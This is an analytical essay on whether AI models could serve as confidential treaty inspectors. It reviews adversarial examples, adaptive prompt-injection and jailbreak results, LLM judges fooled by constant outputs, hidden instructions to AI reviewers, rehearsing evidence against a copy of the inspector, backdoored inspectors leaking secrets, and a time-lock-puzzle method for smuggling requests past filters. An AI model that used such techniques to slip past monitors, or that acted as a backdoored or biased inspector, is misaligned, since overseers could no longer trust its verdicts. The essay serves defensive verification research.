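# Can AI inspectors verify agreements when the inspected party can craft adversarial inputs?

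## What would an AI inspector do, and why might it be fooled?

Verification lets each side of an arms-control agreement find out whether the other is keeping it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) defines it loosely as any method that could make one party "justifiably more confident" that another is following the rules. Nuclear treaties depend on verification. A treaty limiting how states build or use advanced AI would too, because a government that cannot check on its rivals has an incentive to assume the worst of them and cheat as well (Lowy Institute, *AI needs trust*, September 2026).

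The *inspected party* is the state or company whose compliance is in question. It supplies the evidence, and technical papers call it the prover. The *inspecting party*, which those papers call the verifier, wants assurance that the inspected party is complying. Between rival powers, each state would normally play both roles. AMC Insights (2026), a blog at Uppsala University, distinguishes three inspection models, of which states inspecting one another is the most common.

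The best evidence of whether a data centre has trained a prohibited model is also the most secret. It includes the training code, the data and the logs of what ran on which chip, which are the files a rival's intelligence service would most like to have. An inspector who sees enough of them to judge whether the rules were broken will often be able to copy valuable secrets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for the possibility that the inspected party is a government working with all its companies to break the rules undetected. The paper also allows for the inspecting party to be a similar alliance trying to steal the code, the training data and the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

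### The proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the great powers are drifting into a standoff over AI that resembles nuclear deterrence. Each can sabotage a rival's AI project, by cyberattack or worse, if the project looks likely to end in dominance or loss of control. Such a standoff is safer when each side can see what the other is building. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post presenting the paper, Hendrycks suggested that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency, which might be provided by "AIs inspecting code and outputting single-bit compliance signals". On this view, states that would never admit a rival's experts might admit a program whose only output is yes or no.

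An *AI inspector* is an AI model that examines confidential evidence and reports whether the inspected party kept the agreement. In outline, the inspected party loads its files into a machine on its own premises, the model reads them and prints "compliant" or "violation", and the two sides then erase the machine's memory. Nuclear inspectors have a similar but cruder tool called an *information barrier*, which measures something secret, such as a warhead, and shows the inspectors only a simple result.

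Memory wiping, one of the defences Cankaya lists, cannot be used on human inspectors. They remember what they read, and their governments debrief them. Cankaya also counts the compromise of inspectors and guards among the ways secrets might leave a site.

The one-word verdict also limits how much the inspector can leak, and anyone can calculate the limit. A choice between two words carries one bit of information, so an inspector that gives one verdict a month passes on at most twelve bits a year, provided that nothing else, including the timing of the verdict, reaches the outside. The limit matters because the model's maker might have planted a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that the maker can trigger. A backdoored inspector with an unrestricted channel could send its maker whatever it read, but one limited to twelve bits a year could send very little.

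*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling, and wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible.

Scher describes a mechanism similar to the proposal, one of 28 candidates for policing a ban on certain kinds of AI research. An AI would screen the code, experiment logs and research documents of high-risk organisations, among which Scher includes OpenAI and Anthropic. It would report only information relevant to compliance, such as that a piece of code "implements a novel training algorithm". Scher acknowledges that outsiders would have to confirm that the right review happens every time. They would also need reason to believe that the reviewing AI is good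 at the work, is not itself sabotaging the inspection, and can resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that cause a model to disregard its instructions.

Proposals differ on where the model should run. *Auditor in a box* puts a language model inside trusted hardware. The usual candidate is a *secure enclave*, an isolated part of a processor that hides its contents and can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program it is running. Cankaya would start with machines that have no network connection and move to *zero-knowledge proofs* if they mature. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

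No AI agreement known to be in force relies on an inspector of this kind. AMC Insights discusses the inspections that a future "AI Treaty" would need but sets aside whether such a treaty is politically achievable, and the Lowy Institute says work on the verification tools remains to be done. One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* asked for examples of the "confidentiality-preserving AI verifiers" it mentions.

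### What needs an AI, and what does not

Much verification needs no AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes rules built on a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The agreement can state the threshold as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a number of operations per second. Checking the rule means adding up figures and comparing the sum with the limit. The hard part is making sure the figures cover every chip.

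Another fixed check uses a *commitment*, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes data at a given time without revealing them. If the parties record the fingerprint of an approved model, they can later confirm that the file on the data centre's machines is the same model by checking that it yields the same fingerprint. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, and with a sound method nobody knows a practical way to build a different file that matches. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. If the rules can stay this simple, the parties can use fixed checks instead of an AI inspector and avoid the risk that it is fooled.

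Some checks fall in between because they rely on statistical patterns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists several physical signs of training a large model: the number of chips at work, their steady running near peak capacity, and the way they exchange data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a prototype classifier that looks for such signs using only the routine readings that graphics chips give about their own operation, without using the model's weights or training data. They developed it over five rounds in which a monitor and an evader took turns, with 20 families of evasion strategy and nine chip models from four hardware generations. It distinguishes training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

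That is a good result for a classifier that works from so little information. But if the 1.8 percent error rate held across a million jobs, the classifier would get 18,000 of them wrong. Greater accuracy would still not let it answer some of the questions a treaty might raise, because the readings show roughly what kind of work the chips are doing but almost nothing about its subject. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a model produces much the same chip activity when it answers questions about sport as when it answers questions about cybersecurity.

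Some checks depend on a *semantic question*, a question about meaning or purpose that no fixed formula settles, such as what the work is for or whether a training algorithm is "novel". Cankaya regards a state's use of approved models for prohibited purposes, such as fraud or a covert influence campaign, as the hardest violation of all to catch. The fingerprint matches the approved list, the total stays under the limit, and the power consumption is ordinary, so somebody has to read and understand the request and the answer. If a human from the other side isn't allowed to do this, a language model is the obvious candidate.

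The judgement that makes a language model useful here also makes it easier to deceive than a fixed check. A fixed check applies a short, public rule, and a number over the limit stays over the limit however its owner presents it. A cheater therefore has to get around the check, for example by running the forbidden work on chips that nobody counts. A language model's judgement depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody has written down where it draws the line between a marketing campaign and a propaganda campaign. An *adversarial input* is data built deliberately to make a model give a wrong answer, and it exploits places where the model's line is not where its makers believed. *Prompt injection* is a further weakness, specific to language models. They take instructions in the same form as evidence, so text inside the examined material, such as a comment in a program, can act as an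 instruction.

### A million jobs a month

Suppose a data centre logs 1,000,000 jobs a month, where each job is a request to an approved model and the model's answer. Of these, 1,000 have a purpose that the agreement forbids. The inspected party has handed over commitments to all million records, so it cannot swap the records later. The inspecting party picks 3,000 records at random, and the AI inspector reads them and gives a single verdict for the month.

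One job in a thousand is forbidden, so the sample of 3,000 records will contain three forbidden jobs on average, and in about one month in twenty it will contain none. Otherwise, the verdict depends on how the inspector judges those few records. If it finds nothing wrong with them and answers "compliant" despite the violation, the result is called a *miss*.

In a month without forbidden jobs, the inspector might still flag an innocent record as a violation, which would be a *false alarm*. Cankaya notes that an anomaly does not show whether deceit or a software fault caused it. A party that treats every fault as a deliberate breach will soon have no agreement left, and a cheat who knows that faults are common can pass off a real detection as another fault. So the inspecting party cannot protect itself by tuning the inspector to flag everything.

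### The objection

The case against the AI inspector appeared in the same forum discussion as the proposal. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* wrote that for auditing of this sort "you really need to have a solution to adversarial robustness", robustness being a model's ability to answer correctly when someone has built the input to fool it. The commenter gave four premises:

1. The adversary is a state.
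2. It has complete knowledge of the inspector's training process, and probably of its weights.
3. It knows and controls the data that the inspector will read.
4. It never has to show those data to the other side, as long as it passes.

When the agreement is a treaty, the adversary is almost certainly a state. A state is patient and has far more money, computing power and expert staff than any ordinary hacker.

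The claim that the inspected state would know the model's weights needs more argument. Engineers call full knowledge of a model, including its weights, *white-box access*. It lets an attacker compute attacks against a copy. The commenter thinks the state would probably have this access, because it would not sign an inspection deal unless it trusted the auditor to report accurately, and that trust requires looking inside the model. This is uncertain, since a state that controls the output channel already knows that the model can leak only one bit at a time, and might therefore accept a model it cannot examine. But controlling the channel cannot rule out a model that answers "violation" on its maker's orders. A government facing sanctions because of the output of a program it was never allowed to examine would have a fair grievance, and it would foresee this during negotiations.

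Secrecy is also hard to maintain once agreed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers automatic scanning of AI workloads, says that hiding the scan's logic from state adversaries would be challenging, and that some agreements rely on openness and so could not hide it at all. The premise therefore seems reasonable for planning, though it might not hold in a particular case.

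A state with total control of the data could invent all of its records. The state in the example above has less control, because it committed to its records before it knew which ones the inspecting party would draw. But when it ran each job, it could still choose how to word the requests, how to divide a task among them, and what innocent-looking material to put around the incriminating part. Its commitments prevent it from altering a record later, but the record may have been deceptive from the start.

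The last premise is the least familiar, and the commenter puts it as "Never has to show it to you (if they pass the audit)". Confidentiality is the reason to use an AI inspector, but it also helps a party that cheats. If the inspector answers "compliant", no human on the other side ever reads the evidence, so a trick that any attentive person would notice, such as a paragraph of strange text in the middle of a log, only has to fool the model. People usually discover a model's mistakes by looking at some of its cases, which this arrangement deliberately prevents.

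Together, though not individually, the premises allow *rehearsal*, which means testing crafted evidence in private against a copy of the inspector until it passes. An ordinary smuggler learns what gets through customs by trying and is punished for each failure, whereas a state with a copy of the inspector loses only computing time. It can discard ten thousand versions of a forbidden job that the copy catches, run the one that passes, and never show anyone a failed attempt. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how a violator could do this to its workload scanner, by modifying the forbidden workload until the scanner classifies it as compliant.

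The commenter concluded that it "seems unlikely" that anyone could secure an AI auditor built before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task), but did not claim that a robust inspector is impossible. Part of the argument was that Hendrycks and his co-authors are inconsistent. In the commenter's reading, they assume that nobody can practically secure computers against a rival state, and if that is true of data centres, it should be true of the inspector too. The commenter doubted that assumption. Someone who rejects it can also reject this part of the argument, but the four premises do not depend on it.

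Cankaya assumes an opponent just as strong and is less gloomy. The reason is an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, the covert adversary, who wants to cheat but wants even more not to be found out. Such an adversary holds back when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating.

On this view, the inspecting party needs to make the left-hand side large enough, not stop every attempt. Random sampling helps because a single detection is sufficient. But rehearsal lets the state lower the probability of detection before its first real attempt. Cankaya concedes that states can secretly test attacks on replicas, but answers that a real attempt must still get through every layer of defence at once, every time.

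That answer is persuasive for layers of different kinds, such as a network tap, a guard and a seal. It is less persuasive for the semantic judgement, because a disguise that fools the model on one forbidden job may well fool it on the other 999. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly doubted that covert cheats are cheap to catch if verification relies on inspector agents "instead of a hardline FLOP limit or model whitelist".

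### The adversary's task, stated exactly

Write A for the inspector, a function that takes a body of evidence x and returns either "compliant" or "violation". Let v be a violation that the state wants to commit, and let E(v) be the set of all bodies of evidence that the state could present while really carrying out v. The adversary has to find

x in E(v) such that A(x) = "compliant".

The result of an inspection also depends on chance, because the inspecting party samples records and a language model's answers can vary between runs. The state will then settle for an x that passes with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk of exposure it will accept.

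The compatibility condition, which requires x to belong to E(v), is easy to overlook. Without it, the state could fool any inspector, even a perfect one, by submitting records copied from an honest data centre. The inspector would pass them because they accurately show compliance, but at a different site. This failure comes from a broken link between the evidence and the events, not from a lack of adversarial robustness, so a more capable model would not fix it.

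With the condition in place, a state that cheats still needs its forbidden jobs to produce what it wants, which limits how far it can disguise them. If it wants propaganda but disguises its requests so thoroughly that the approved model returns harmless travel writing, it passes the inspection but gains nothing. Milder disguises still require extra computing or give poorer results. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recognises this loss of efficiency but warns that in some situations a violator may find it worth bearing. An inspector has done its job if an adversary can fool it only by making the violation useless, so a great deal depends on how large the loss is for a given violation, which is an empirical question.

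The condition also makes this problem different from the one that laboratories usually study. In the classic experiment on image recognition, the attacker may change a photograph only in ways a person wouldn't notice. The inspected party's evidence can look like anything, as long as it looks innocent to A. However, the attacker in the image experiment can set each pixel at will, whereas the record of a job has to come from a job that ran and produced something useful. A success rate from one setting can't be assumed to hold in the other, where the true rate could be higher or lower.

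Defenders can improve A, or they can shrink E(v) so that fewer deceptive bodies of evidence are available. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network cables compute fingerprints of the traffic as it passes, which removes from E(v) every record the state might have composed afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras in data centres and checks on the buildings' design, so that no hidden room holds a cluster of unrecorded chips. Without measures like these, E(v) contains the honest records of the declared site while the violation runs next door, and even a very intelligent inspector could not detect the violation from those records.

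A deception that works now may also be caught later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a hypothetical language model that reviews usage logs. Its operators would update it as AI improves, so it could recheck old logs and find deceptions that an earlier version missed. If the commitments prevent the inspected party from changing old evidence, and it must still produce that evidence on request, x has to satisfy the present A and every later one, even though the party can test x only against inspectors that already exist.

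## How well do AI models resist inputs built to fool them?

Researchers were looking for an x that fools a given A before today's language models existed. In 2014, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel photographs it had labelled correctly. The classifier labelled an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich, for example. These altered pictures, which researchers called adversarial examples, were among the first adversarial inputs that anyone studied closely.

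Such pictures turned out to take little computation to find. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. An attacker would have to run the classifier about 150,000 times to learn by trial how its error responds to each number. With white-box access, the attacker can instead compute all those responses, together called the gradient, in one backward pass through the network. That takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Developers use the same method to train the model, so the software for training it can also be used to attack it.

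The gradient also shows why invisible changes are enough. Let gᵢ be the response of the error to the i-th number, and let the attacker change each number by at most ε. The largest change in the error is then roughly

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

Each term may be tiny, but there are 150,528 of them, and the attacker can make them all push the same way.

Researchers proposed defences, but most failed soon after publication. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they showed that several new defences only made the gradient hard to compute, and that an attacker could approximate it. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though their inventors had tried to test them against attackers who adapt to the defence.

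These failures led to the standard now called *adaptive evaluation*, in which the tester knows how the defence works, designs the attack specifically against it, and has plenty of computing power. A test with a fixed list of old attacks shows only that the defence stops those attacks. One defence for image models has held up fairly well. It generates fresh attacks throughout training and trains the model on them, but it protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

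### Twelve defences for language models

Gradients help attackers less with text than with images. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token slightly the way they can a pixel. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known gradient method that needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a string of 20 tokens. This difficulty protects language models less than it might, because people are good at fooling them by hand, which they never were with image classifiers.

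The study, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning (in which an attacking model learns from its successes), an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human attackers. All four repeatedly propose inputs, score the results, and keep and revise the best ones, as an inspected party would when rehearsing.

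Three of the defences rely on carefully worded instructions to the model. Two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, let through as few as 1 percent of the attacks in a standard fixed set, but the adaptive search beat both more than 95 percent of the time. Reinforcement-learning attacks beat the third, RPO, 98 percent of the time. Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues achieved a 96 percent success rate against one of them, MetaSecAlign, compared with the 2 percent its developers had reported. Their attack succeeded every time against the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

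Four more defences are filters, separate models that classify a text as safe or unsafe. The search got past three of them about 90 percent of the time or more, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time. The last two defences depend on keeping a secret from the attacker. One of these, MELON, runs the model a second time on a hidden dummy task and compares its actions in the two runs. The search beat MELON in 95 percent of cases when the attacker had the full design, and keeping the design secret only reduced that to 76 percent.

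Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is clearest where Nasr and colleagues ran both on the same benchmark, a set of simulated office tasks in which an AI agent reads material containing a planted instruction. In the adaptive tests, the attack on a scenario counts as successful if the search finds at least one attack that works within 800 queries.

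| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
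| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The search broke GPT-5 Mini in about half to four-fifths of the scenarios, although a test using only the fixed attack would have made the model look immune, with or without a defence. When the search succeeded, it typically needed around a hundred queries or fewer, which a state could easily run.

PIGuard scored better, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 percent with no defence to 39 percent. A filter that stops so much legitimate work will stop some attacks too, and in an inspection it would cause false alarms.

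The human part of the study was an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while the people together succeeded in all of them. The best single competitor succeeded in 75 percent. Most individual attempts failed, however. With the MELON defence in place, at most 2.4 percent of submissions worked on any of the six models tested, but the competition still produced 69 successful attacks against the defence.

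Some of these results overstate the danger to an AI inspector. Most of the filters were fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a treaty would presumably use a model that understands text far better. The study also excluded defences that make the agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the attacks could rarely work against them. An inspector's actions can be protected in a similar way, by giving it no tools and no choice about which records to open, but its verdict can't be, because it has to depend on the evidence.

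### Judges, reviewers and the people they judge

An attacker only needs an AI inspector to give the wrong answer, so experiments on language models as judges are more direct evidence than experiments on agents, which test whether a model can be tricked into actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that returned the same fixed text to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark, the judge gave that text a win rate of 86.5 percent against a strong model's real answers, although a person glancing at a single response would have noticed that it didn't answer the question.

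Language models that review scientific papers have the same weakness. In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), Rui Ye and colleagues found that authors could steer a model's review by inserting text into their manuscript. In their simulation, manipulating 5 percent of reviews caused 12 percent of the papers that belonged in the top 30 percent to drop out of that group. This also hurt honest authors, because reviewers rank papers against each other.

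Nasr and colleagues ran into this problem when they used automatic scoring to guide their attacks. The attacking model sometimes found inputs that scored high without achieving anything. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand, and the competition used human judges for disputed entries, but confidential inspection rules out such human review.

Models can also have biases that no attacker created. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. It also accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than another recent model, Claude Opus 5. These effects are modest, but an inspector of data-centre logs will mostly be reading the output of AI models, surrounded by claims about who approved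 what. An inspected party that knew of such a bias could write its records to exploit it without including anything that looks like an attack.

Inputs built to fool AI have also appeared outside the laboratory. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research manuscripts posted online by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white text or tiny type, and told any AI reading the paper to give a positive review or not to mention faults. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who let an AI do their work.

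These authors were academics with no special resources and little to gain, yet some of them hid instructions to the reviewer in their papers as soon as they suspected it was a machine. The trick was crude. A reader could expose it by selecting the text on the page, and a simple program can compare what a file contains with what it displays. But journalists could find the instructions only because the manuscripts were public. If the papers had gone to a sealed AI reviewer that returned "accept" or "reject", no reader would have had the text to check.

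### The models of autumn 2026

Developers now publish prompt-injection results for new models, and the best models have become much harder to fool. Many of the figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions and turns the successful attacks into a benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025 a single strong attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with a hundred. Some rivals' rates reached 92 percent.

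By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.1 percent after one attempt and 1.0 percent after fifteen, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks. For the same month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 8.5 percent after fifteen attempts on a nearly identical set, down from 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both developers have since released newer versions, including those in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November.

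The number of attempts makes a great difference to how these figures look. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra withstood 99.79 percent of individual prompt injections. At that rate, an attacker who made a thousand independent attempts would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

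Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who keeps trying gains less than the formula predicts. With p = 4.7 percent, the formula gives 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred, but the measured figures for Opus 4.5 were 33.6 and 63 percent. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others. This is mildly encouraging for the defender, but an inspected party can choose where to try and would look for the easy scenarios.

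The single-attempt rate is the relevant figure for a treaty if a state cannot rehearse its inputs, since it then faces the inspector only once with each record. If it can rehearse them, the rate for hundreds or thousands of attempts applies instead.

A benchmark of collected attacks is also a fixed test, even if the collection is good. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0 percent attack success rate against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts. In the later card, Anthropic put the figure at 4.8 percent, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

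Anthropic warns against relying on static benchmarks, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, and also reports adaptive tests. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trained on 40 coding scenarios and then had 200 attempts at each one. An older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts against the same model and scenarios, and at least once in all 40.

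In a second run, Opus 5 had extra safeguards, with probes that inspect incoming material for planted instructions. These cut the newer attacker's success rate to 18.21 percent of attempts, but the attacker still broke every scenario at least once. The safeguards are a real improvement against an ordinary criminal, but they help less against someone who can rehearse the attack.

Fable 5.1 resisted the injection in all 2,826 requests it answered itself. The newer attacker succeeded in 56.87 percent of attempts in the Fable 5.1 test and broke 38 of 40 scenarios, but every successful attack was on a request answered by an older model, Opus 4.8. A safety classifier had sent about 64 percent of the requests to Opus 4.8 because they looked like dangerous cybersecurity work.

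This is the best recent result, and it could mean that the robustness an inspector needs is closer than the headline percentages suggest, but the evidence for that is not yet strong. The requests that reached Fable 5.1 were a filtered subset. Anthropic also says that Gray Swan trained the older version of Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, and it mentions no retraining of the newer version against Fable 5.1. An attacker who had practised on Fable 5.1 might have done better. The mixed result is also a warning for inspectors, because an attacker only has to fool whichever of a system's models reads the evidence.

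Results also vary by setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that attackers succeeded 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th attempt when it operated a computer through the screen. Seven months later the pattern had reversed. Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 when the model operated a computer, and coding had become the more vulnerable setting. So a good score on one kind of material doesn't reliably predict a good score on another, and nobody has published scores for reading data-centre logs under a treaty.

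### Does a more capable model resist better?

Newer, more capable models resist prompt injection much better than their predecessors. Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and much harder to inject, and the same is true of Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5. But this trend doesn't show that capability alone brings robustness, because developers train for both at the same time. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to training against attacks generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker, much as researchers earlier trained image models on adversarial images.

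Comparisons within a generation suggest that more capable models don't necessarily resist attacks better. Claude Sonnet 5 is less capable than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes as its most capable model at the time. In coding, the older version of the Shade attacker succeeded in only 0.3 percent of attempts on Sonnet 5, against 9.26 percent on Fable 5.1 with its fallback and 2.68 percent on Opus 5. The newer version also succeeded less often on Sonnet 5 (19.47 percent) than on Opus 5 (90.93 percent). Letting the model reason before it acts had no consistent effect. It halved the newer version's success rate on Sonnet 5 and slightly raised it on Opus 5.

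More capable models also help the attacker. The search in Nasr and colleagues' study used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a state could use its best model. Whether a future AI inspector can resist a future attacker therefore depends partly on which side has the better model, and there is no reason to expect a large gap in a treaty between leading AI powers.

### From the tests to an inspection

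Nearly all of these experiments let the attacker write whatever it likes in the part of the input it controls. An inspected party has less freedom, because it must meet the compatibility condition and its records must agree with one another. Cross-checks can restrict it further. A trick that works only as a paragraph of odd text may be impossible to fit into the log of a real job, or may make the job fail.

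Two pieces of evidence suggest that such conditions aren't enough to protect the defender. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker had to use a single text both to convince a detector that the text was harmless and to make a second model do a different task from the one assigned. The inspected party has a similar problem, because its evidence has to pass inspection and its job still has to work. The defence's inventors had reported that it missed almost nothing. The attack got past it in every case, and the second model did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

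The other comes from malware. A malicious phone app that slips past a classifier is useless if it no longer runs, so the attacker can't alter it freely. In 2020 Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, changed real Android malware while keeping it working, and still evaded a leading classifier and a hardened version of it. But an attacker can add a lot to an app without breaking it, and may have much less room to alter records that several independent devices have measured.

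A state has advantages that no study's attacker had. Anthropic calls its Shade tests deliberately permissive to the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. Neither limit applies if a state can rehearse before an inspection. A state could also spend years and a large budget on its attack, while the competitors in the human study had a web page and a share of $20,000.

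On the other hand, a state needs more than an occasional success. In the data centre with a million jobs a month, a random sample contains three forbidden records on average. If each disguised record passes 91 percent of the time, which is the newer Shade's rate against Opus 5, and the outcomes are independent, all the sampled records would pass in about three months out of four. The chance of getting through a whole year undetected would be under 5 percent. A state that fears exposure would want a far more reliable trick, and it could find one by rehearsing.

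An inspected party can also deceive an AI inspector without prompt injection. A propaganda job described throughout as market research contains no planted instruction, so a model that ignores every injection might still misclassify it. Jailbreak tests are closer to this case because they measure whether a model detects a forbidden purpose behind an innocent story. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, including those by attackers who adapt over several turns. But a model can refuse a request that looks like a jailbreak, whereas an inspector has to decide whether a job breaks the agreement and can't call every ambiguous one a violation.

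Among published tests, those using Shade most resemble the treaty setting in how the attacker prepares, because Shade practises on the same scenarios in which it is later tested. The attacks on filters are closest in the form of the output, which is a verdict of safe or unsafe. In those tests the attacker could also see the filter's confidence score, as a state with a copy of the inspector could. The hidden instructions in manuscripts are closest in the attacker's motive. For evidence tied to physical events, the closest test is Rahman and Tajdari's contest between a monitor and an evader over chip readings. The monitor did well, but its task required no reading comprehension.

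None of these tests combines the conditions. In a direct test, a well-funded team would get a copy of the inspector and a real cluster, and would run forbidden jobs that must yield useful results. The testers would lock the records as the jobs run and count how many forbidden jobs the inspector misses. A laboratory or a government institute could run this test now, without a treaty.

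## Do theorems rule out a robust AI inspector?

Experiments show which attacks people have found. A proof could show that every inspector of a given kind has inputs that fool it, or that no input within a certain range fools a particular inspector. Researchers have proved results of both types, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold in an inspection.

The best-known negative result concerns *filters*, here meaning programs that read a request before it reaches a language model and either pass or reject it. Like an AI inspector, a filter gives one of two answers about text from a possibly hostile source. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models no efficient filter can separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

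In their setting, a powerful model will answer harmful requests that reach it, so a filter must block them while letting ordinary requests through. The filter's builders can query the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights and runs much faster than the model. Commercial filters fit this description. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

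### A puzzle that takes time

The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that anyone can make quickly but that take a chosen amount of computation to solve, however many processors the solver has. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed one in 1996. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, picks a number r, and hands over n and r. The solution is

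r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the solver can't share the work among many chips. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

A toy puzzle might use p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker finds that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets 2^4 = 16 at once. If t were a billion and n had 2,048 binary digits, the solver would need a billion squarings and the maker a few thousand multiplications.

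Cryptographers have long believed that the solver has no shortcut, but nobody has proved it. A quantum computer able to factor n would have a shortcut, so newer puzzles are based on a different problem.

### How the request gets past the filter

The attack in the proof has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key, and scrambles the puzzle so that the whole package looks like random bits.
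3. Language models write by picking each next word at random, with likelier words picked more often. The attacker has a model write an innocent request, but supplies the package in place of the random numbers. The result reads like any other request, for a poem, say.
4. The guarded model works back from the words to the package, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful request and answers it.

A filter that could tell this poem request from a real one could also tell the package from random bits. That would mean extracting information about the puzzle without enough time to solve it, which the assumption rules out. The filter therefore has to treat the two requests alike, however much training data it has, and if it rejects both, it also rejects requests from honest users.

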